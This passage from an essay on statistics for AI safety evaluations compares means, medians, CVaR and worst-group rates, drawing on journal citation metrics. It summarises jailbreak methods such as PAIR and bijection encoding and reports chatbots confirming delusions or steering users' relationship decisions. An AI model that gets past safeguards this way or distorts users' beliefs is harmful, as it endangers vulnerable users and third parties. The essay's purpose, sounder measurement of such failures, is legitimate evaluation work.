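A weekly rate also doesn't show how many people show such signs over a year. The annual share would be 0.15% if the same users did so every week, but 7.8% if no user did so in more than one week. Both cases have the same total number of user-weeks, but the first involves long-lasting distress in a small group and the second involves brief episodes among many people.

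The number of people affected can grow while the rate stays the same. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. If the October 2025 rate of 0.15% still applied, that would be at least 1.35 million people.

All these rates measure how often signs of distress appear in users' messages, and most such messages may receive good answers. Estimating the number of bad answers also requires the failure rate on these messages in ordinary use. OpenAI published only relative changes in that rate, such as an estimated 65% reduction for conversations about suicide and self-harm.

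OpenAI did publish failure rates from tests. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, an automated grader scored the updated GPT-5 as behaving as intended 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. The 8% failure rate should not be applied to the 1.8 million weekly messages. OpenAI explains in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card that it built the tests around cases its models had handled badly, so the tests' error rates do not represent average traffic.

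False alarms add uncertainty. If 0.01% of messages show real signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.01% of the others will flag about 0.019% of all messages, and more than half of its flags will be wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that it accepts some false positives to find more real cases, and that small changes in measurement can change its figures considerably. Clinicians who rated the model's answers also disagreed, about a quarter of the time, on whether an answer was acceptable.

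Harm can also depend on a combination of messages, none of which looks dangerous alone. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes users who show signs of harmful intent in one conversation and make a related, ordinary-looking request in another. A per-message failure rate could count the answer to the second request as harmless. OpenAI now gives the model short, temporary notes about earlier warning signs. In its tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. Without the starting rate, readers can't tell whether that was a rise from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%.

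Time spent with a chatbot is just as uneven. Teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and less than 2% of them use it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). If the average were 15 minutes and 2% of teenagers spent three hours on a given day, that 2% would account for almost a quarter of the total time. They would have far more opportunities to receive a bad answer than the average suggests, although long use is not itself a harm.

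### Disempowerment by topic

Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that the AI could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment or take over personal decisions. They call this disempowerment potential. Claude models screened the conversations and rated each kind of potential from none to severe.

The most common severe kind was distortion of reality, such as confirming a delusion, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these daily. Signs that a user had adopted or acted on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, including cases where the potential was only moderate. Sharma and colleagues think this is probably a lower limit, because people who later regret following advice may never return to mention it.

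The severe rate of 0.076% is based on about 1,140 cases, so chance alone would shift it by only about 0.004 percentage points either way. The ratings are a larger source of uncertainty. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but moderate and severe are only one level apart, so this agreement only weakly supports the severe rate.

Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in roughly 5% of those about health and of those about society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up roughly 40% of all conversations. These rates include moderate cases and all three kinds of potential, so comparing 8% with 0.076% does not measure the effect of topic.

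The large share of software conversations can make the overall rate misleading. Suppose 0.5% of software conversations and 3% of all others are affected. Out of 100 conversations, 40 of them about software, two would be affected on average. If the number of software conversations rose to 140 and nothing else changed, the overall rate would fall from 2% to 1.25%, but the expected number of affected conversations would rise from 2 to 2.5.

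Moderate or severe potential was also more common in conversations where users showed greater vulnerability or dependence on the AI. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. The researchers analysed each conversation separately to protect privacy, so they could not tell whether the 76,000 conversations a day would involve 76,000 people or far fewer who returned repeatedly.

Average user satisfaction would not reveal the problem, because in a separate set of conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of positive ratings than the rest. Moderate and severe cases also seemed to become more common in that set between late 2024 and late 2025, but a change in who chose to give ratings could explain the trend.

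Some of the people at risk were not users. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which the AI firmly labelled someone in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and recommended what to do about the relationship. If the advice is bad and the user follows it, the other person may bear much of the harm, but a per-user rate does not count that person.

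## What to report with the average or in its place

Critics of averages have proposed many figures to report beside the mean or in its place. Each fixes a particular fault, and some that work well for citations fail for rare harms. The first section's 1,000 prompts are a convenient test. Of these, 900 succeed 0.1% of the time, 90 succeed 5% of the time and ten succeed 90% of the time, for a mean of 1.44%.

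### Medians and geometric means

The median corrects the flaw that Seglen described, because it gives the citation count of a journal's middle article. In citation counts from 2018 for 982 journals, the median was typically 36% lower than the mean for 135 journals in experimental medicine, 50% lower for 159 in general medicine and 31% lower for the top three in every subject category.

Ranking journals in the two medical fields by median instead of mean left their order much the same. But because medians are nearly always whole numbers, the number of separate ranks fell to 13 in each field, and 62 of the general medicine journals tied at zero. So although the median describes the typical article better than the mean does, it is less useful for telling journals apart.

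Thomson Reuters, which published the impact factor before Clarivate, gave ties as a reason for not reporting medians. The Scholarly Kitchen added a second reason: the company counted citations to each journal without matching all of them to articles. A mean requires only the total number of citations and the number of articles, but a median requires the citation count for each article. Similarly, if an AI developer publishes only an attack success rate, nobody outside the company can calculate any of the alternatives.

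The median is close to useless for rare harms. It is 0.1% in the test set, and it would still be 0.1% if 499 of the 1,000 prompts succeeded every time, although the mean would be about 50%. With one attempt per prompt, every result is 0 or 1, so the median is zero whenever fewer than half of the attempts succeed, even if the model gives dangerous help on 49% of requests.

The geometric mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. It is the *n*th root of the product of *n* values, or equivalently

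$$G = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log x_i\right)$$

The geometric mean is calculated from the logarithms of the citation counts, which reduces the influence of a single highly cited paper. Franceschet's invented journal with 1, 1, 1 and 97 citations has a mean of 25 and a geometric mean of 3.1. One uncited article makes the geometric mean zero, so analysts usually add 1 to every count first and subtract 1 from the result. A reader of The Scholarly Kitchen recommended a closely related figure, the lognormal mean, because it removes the skew and allows error bars of unequal length.

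A few very high values have little effect on the geometric mean. This makes it attractive for citations but dangerous for safety, because a company that tried to improve it would work on the wrong prompts. In the test set, the mean is 1.44% and the geometric mean is 0.15%. Halving the success probability of the ten worst prompts would lower the mean to 0.99%, but would lower the geometric mean by less than 1% of its value. Halving the probability of the 900 safest prompts would lower the geometric mean by almost half and barely change the mean.

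### Percentile scores

Leydesdorff (2012), in *Alternatives to the Journal Impact Factor*, recommends scoring each paper by its percentile in a reference set, such as all the papers in its field. His Integrated Impact Indicator, or I3, adds up these scores:

$$I3 = \sum_i x_i\, n(x_i)$$

where *n*(*xᵢ*) is the number of papers at percentile *xᵢ*. A paper at the 99th percentile adds 99 to the total whether it has 100 citations or 6,000, so a single paper like Sheldrick's SHELX article could not transform a journal's score. This repairs the instability of the mean. A suitable reference set also allows for differences between fields.

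The choice can reverse a ranking. Among 65 journals in library and information science, *MIS Quarterly* had the highest impact factor in 2009 and the *Journal of the American Society for Information Science and Technology* (JASIST) came seventh. When the journals were ranked by I3, the two exchanged places. Leydesdorff concludes that the impact factor wrongly suggests that *MIS Quarterly* had more impact.

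Much of the reversal comes from size, because I3 is a sum and JASIST had published 375 papers to *MIS Quarterly*'s 66. When the scores are divided by the number of papers, *MIS Quarterly* is ahead again, by a factor of 1.5. Leydesdorff also found that JASIST's 66 most cited papers had significantly more citations than *MIS Quarterly*'s 66, but that compares the top 18% of one journal with all of the other. He acknowledges the difference between total and average impact, and argues that a leading scientist's team has more impact than the scientist alone even if its average is lower. I3 measures total impact better than the impact factor does, but it does not show that the average was wrong.

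Percentiles don't show how far apart cases are, which matters a great deal for harm. Suppose a tester pools the first model's results on the test set with those of a second model, on which all 1,000 prompts succeed 1.44% of the time. If tied results share their middle percentile, the first model's prompts have an average percentile of 30 and the second model's have 70, so the first looks much safer. The first model's average percentile would be the same if its ten worst prompts succeeded 6% of the time instead of 90%.

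A special case of I3, the share of papers among the most cited 10% of their field, transfers better to safety. Many university rankings use this measure, which is a percentile score with only two classes. The equivalent for safety is the share of prompts above a fixed level of danger. For example, 1% of prompts in the test set succeed more than half the time. The level should be fixed in advance rather than set as a percentile, because a tenth of prompts would still be in the top tenth even if every model became more dangerous.

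### Publishing the whole distribution

Larivière and colleagues wanted journals to publish their full citation distributions, and a few soon did, including *Acta Crystallographica Section A*. The practice spread slowly until June 2018, when Clarivate added a chart of citation counts to every journal's profile (Clarivate, *What's new in JCR?*). The chart shows how many items received each number of citations up to 50, and has one more bar for higher counts. It separates articles from reviews and gives a median for each, rounded up, according to Clarivate's help page *Journal Profile*.

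Clarivate's *An Introduction to Journal Impact Factor (JIF)* still lists these charts among the features for subscribers. Since June 2023, Clarivate has printed the impact factor to one decimal place instead of three to encourage people to consider other indicators. Clarivate's *A primer on ties in the JCR* describes a trial on 2021 data in which this change raised the number of tied entomology journals from 4 to 83. Clarivate thus accepted many ties, which its predecessor had cited as a reason to avoid medians.

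Public access to the data is limited. Clarivate's 2026 guide forbids broad republication, but Occam's Typewriter's *Ready-made citation distributions are a boost for responsible research assessment* (2018) reports that a Clarivate employee confirmed in 2018 that journals may publish their own charts with attribution.

Phil Davis, who wrote The Scholarly Kitchen's post on *eLife* and *PLOS Biology*, doubted that charts would reduce misuse. An editor can stretch an axis or widen the bars to make almost any point, but cannot do that to a median. A reader's deeper objection was that if the mistake is judging a paper by its journal, describing the journal in more detail does not correct it. That is right about hiring committees, but the objection is weaker for a safety test, where the developer often wants to know about and repair the prompts themselves.

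A chart of safety results is informative only if the tester tries each prompt repeatedly, because single attempts would give only two bars. With 20 attempts on each prompt in the test set, about 914 prompts would show no success, 76 would show between one and ten, and the ten most dangerous would form a separate group with more than ten. If all 1,000 prompts instead had a 1.44% chance of success on each attempt, about 748 would show no success and none would show more than ten.

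### The worst group

A worst-group rate is the highest failure rate among the subpopulations in a test. In the midterm election test, it would have shown that one chatbot was wrong a third of the time, even though the average error rate was 13.9%. If the test set's labels put the ten most dangerous prompts in a separate category, the worst-group rate is 90%.

The worst group's rate depends entirely on how the prompts are labeled. If the tester sorts them into ten categories of 100, and each category contains one of the ten dangerous prompts, nine of the 5% prompts and 90 of the safest, then every category has a rate of 1.44%, and the worst group's rate is the same as the average.

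Rates measured on small groups are also imprecise. Nine successes in ten attempts on ten prompts give a Wilson interval from 60% to 98%. The highest of several measured rates also tends to overstate the true rate, because it is often high partly by chance. If a tester tries 1,000 prompts once each, in 20 categories of 50, and every prompt has a 1.44% chance of success, the highest of the 20 measured rates will average 5.2%. A developer could then spend weeks on a category that is no more dangerous than the others. Retesting the apparent worst category on new prompts removes this bias.

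### CVaR and the worst prompts

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst given share of cases, and it needs no labels. For the worst 5% of the test set, it averages 50 prompts, made up of the ten at 90% and 40 of those at 5%:

$$\text{CVaR} = \frac{10 \times 0.90 + 40 \times 0.05}{50} = 22\%$$

The next table applies it to the three sets of 1,000 prompts from the first section.

| | Three groups | All at 1.44% | 16 at 90%, the rest never |
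|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.44% | 1.44% | 1.44% |
| Median | 0.1% | 1.44% | 0% |
| Geometric mean | 0.15% | 1.44% | 0% |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 22% | 1.44% | 28.8% |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) ranks the concentrated sets as the most dangerous, while the median and the geometric mean rank them as the safest.

These are true values, which a tester has to estimate. With one attempt per prompt, about 14 of the worst 50 results are successes and the rest are failures. As long as the measured mean is below 5%, the measured CVaR is then 20 times that mean, whatever the distribution. With five attempts per prompt, the measured CVaR would be about 21% for the set in which every prompt succeeds 1.44% of the time, because the "worst" prompts are the ones that happened to succeed. Even with 100 attempts per prompt, it would be about 4.4%. To avoid this, the tester can choose the worst 5% of prompts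 from one batch of attempts and measure their success rate on a second batch.

#### The SHARP study

The most detailed case for CVaR in AI safety comes from Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*. They gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models. Three AI judges rated each answer from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability. If *hᵢ* is the combined rating on one of these four dimensions, the score for the answer is essentially

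$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{4}\log(1-h_i)$$

The score is zero for a harmless answer and rises steeply as any rating approaches 1. Abhishek and colleagues compared each model's mean score with its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over its worst 5% of prompts. They argue that the mean doesn't show how bad the worst results are, and that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail risk.

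Their own results do not support this. The next table shows seven of the 11 models. Its last column, calculated from the other two figures, is the share of a model's total score that comes from its worst 5% of prompts.

| Model | Mean (rank) | CVaR (rank) | Share from worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 (1) | 1.689 (1) | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 (2) | 3.782 (3) | 42% |
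| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 (3) | 3.499 (2) | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 (6) | 4.519 (6) | 30% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 (7) | 5.286 (7) | 22% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 (8) | 5.735 (8) | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 (11) | 8.397 (11) | 19% |

The mean and CVaR rank the 11 models in the same order, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro change places. Those two differ by 3% on the mean and 8% on CVaR, and their confidence intervals overlap on both, though Abhishek and colleagues correctly point out that overlap alone does not prove the difference is due to chance. Wherever one model's CVaR is at least twice another's, its mean is at least 2.8 times the other's. The models gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat rank seventh and eighth on both measures, and the difference in their CVaRs is within the range of chance, although an appendix presents them as a "decision flip" between the two measures.

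Abhishek and colleagues also write that CVaR separates the models more widely than the mean does. It does in absolute terms, but the highest mean is 14 times the lowest, while the highest CVaR is only five times the lowest. Neither comparison means much, because the scores are not probabilities of harm, and nobody knows whether a score of 8 is twice as bad as a score of 4.

Someone choosing among these 11 models would therefore have lost almost nothing by using the mean. This doesn't show that the mean is always enough, because the models' average scores differ so much that their tails could hardly have come in a very different order. A choice between two models with nearly equal means is a harder test, and *SHARP* has little evidence on that, since CVaR can't separate most of its closest pairs either. Similarly, using medians for the journals changed the description of each journal but left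 their order nearly the same.

CVaR is more useful here for describing a model than for ranking it. About 45 prompts account for more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total score, so work on those prompts could remove much of the measured risk. For Llama 3.1 405B, the worst 45 account for less than a fifth, so the problem is spread across the set. Each model answered each prompt only once, so some of the worst results may be bad luck. Two of the three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested.

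### Attacks with many settings

An average over prompts can also conceal a choice made before the test. Many jailbreaks have settings, such as the style of the request or the number of examples, and a researcher may report only the setting that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two further figures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) shows how far the best setting is above the average one:

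$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

Union coverage is the share of prompts on which at least one setting succeeded.

They tested nine settings of the PAIR attack on 100 harmful requests. In PAIR, one model keeps rewriting a request to another. They also tested 36 settings of bijection learning, which teaches the model a code and then sends the request in that code.

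| Attack and model | Best setting | Mean of settings | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

Reporting only the rate at the best setting, on the grounds that an attacker will use that setting, leaves out the prompts that only other settings can reach. On Llama 3.1 8B, those were 26 of the 100. Maple and colleagues still consider the best rate worth reporting, and the other figures take little extra work when the researchers have already run all the settings to find the best one.

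Both measures depend heavily on which settings a researcher includes. On Mistral 7B, the best bijection setting left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request was in effect not encoded. VSM is 0.19 across the six settings of this kind, but 0.80 when the average also includes the 30 settings with a real code, most of which almost never worked. A researcher could therefore raise VSM by adding useless settings or lower it by dropping them.

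Union coverage has a different weakness, because every extra setting is also an extra attempt. In the test set, ten settings with the same success probabilities would have a VSM near zero but a union coverage of 5.5%, which is the same as ASR@10. Maple and colleagues may be right to interpret their gaps as evidence that different settings break different prompts, but PAIR's three styles together broke 88% of prompts on Mistral 7B, less than the 93% expected if they had succeeded independently of one another. Running the best setting as many times as there are settings would show how much of the coverage comes from repetition.

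### Borrowing strength from other groups

Rates for small groups are noisy, and a single overall rate ignores the differences between groups. Hierarchical models compromise by estimating a rate for every group and pulling each estimate towards the others, more strongly for groups with less data. The estimate for a prompt with five clean attempts, in the section on typical cases, worked this way.

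*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version for subjects and their subdivisions. The method assumes that the rates of the subdivisions within a subject follow a shared beta distribution, which it estimates from all the subdivisions. It then weights the subdivisions by their practical importance to get a rate for the subject.

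Government institutes use such models. The UK's AI Security Institute developed a framework called HiBayES for results with several levels, such as repeated attempts within questions and questions within subjects. The institute argues that conventional analysis does not track uncertainty across these levels and can therefore overestimate or underestimate what an AI model can do. NIST's publication on statistical models uses a related method to separate the sources of variance and estimate each question's difficulty. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) treats prompt templates and other settings as the cases, so a tester needs only a few runs of each setting to estimate how much results vary between them.

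The test set shows both the benefit and the danger. Suppose first that a category has 3 successes in 50 attempts, a raw rate of 6%, and that the rates of all the categories follow a beta distribution with *a* = 1.44 and *b* = 98.56. This distribution has a mean of 1.44%, and the rates differ little between categories. The estimate for this category is (1.44 + 3) / (100 + 50), or 3.0%, which is a sensible correction for bad luck.

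Suppose that the ten dangerous prompts form one category, and nine of them succeed when the tester tries each once. The same beta distribution would give an estimate of (1.44 + 9) / (100 + 10), or 9.5%, for a category whose true rate is 90%. If the tester instead fits the distribution to categories that vary as much as the prompts in the test set do, *a* is about 0.011 and *b* about 0.74, and the estimate is 84%. A model that assumes the categories are alike can therefore greatly underestimate the rate for the most dangerous one, so a report should print the raw counts beside the adjusted rates.

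Testers can check the adjustment where they already have complete results. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) treats the results of a fully graded benchmark as the true values, draws a 10% sample, estimates each group's rate from it and compares the estimates with the true values. It repeats the draw 100 times. Before using the adjustment on a new safety test, testers could run a similar check on an old one to see whether the adjustment tends to hide dangerous groups.

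### The costs of more figures

Tail statistics use fewer cases, so they are less precise. In *SHARP*, comparing CVaRs separated 44 of the 55 pairs of models, while a test that used all 901 prompts separated 48, even after correcting for 55 comparisons.

Comparing many groups produces false alarms. If a tester compares two equally safe models in 20 independent categories, and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one. The tester can correct for this, but the correction makes real differences harder to detect.

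A longer list of measures also gives a developer more room to choose a flattering one. Compared with the set in which every prompt succeeds 1.44% of the time, the test set is equally safe by the mean, 14 times safer by the median and 15 times more dangerous by CVaR, and all three comparisons are correct. The best protection is to name the main figure, the groups and the share of cases to count as the tail before running the test, and to publish the result for every prompt so that others can calculate the other measures. The tester can keep the prompts private by publishing the results under code numbers.

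Some readers will look at only one number whatever else a report contains, as a commenter on The Scholarly Kitchen's post predicted about journals. The mean is the best choice for a reader who needs the expected number of failures. A reader worried about a persistent attacker should get ASR@N instead, with N stated.

### A report on the 1,000 prompts

Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts on every prompt, in two batches of 50, using the first batch to choose the worst 5% of prompts and the second to measure them. The ten dangerous prompts all have the same category label. A short report could contain these figures.

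| Figure | Result | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate per attempt | 1.44% (standard error for new prompts: 0.29 points) | Expected number of failures |
| Prompts that succeed more than half the time | 10 of 1,000 | Size of the most urgent repair |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 22% | Severity of the tail |
| Highest rate in any category | 90%, from ten prompts | Where to start |
| ASR@100 | 18.5% | Risk from an attacker who repeats requests |
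| Judge's false positive rate | 0%, by assumption | Whether to believe the other rows |

The full test takes 100,000 answers. A tester who can collect far fewer could try every prompt once and then make 100 more attempts on each of the roughly 14 that succeed. This takes about 2,400 answers and finds nine of the ten most dangerous prompts on average. But it would miss most of the prompts with a 5% success rate, so it could not replace the full test for estimating ASR@100.

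The last row of the table is easy to leave out but important, because a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, would raise the measured ASR@100 from 18.5% to about 70%.
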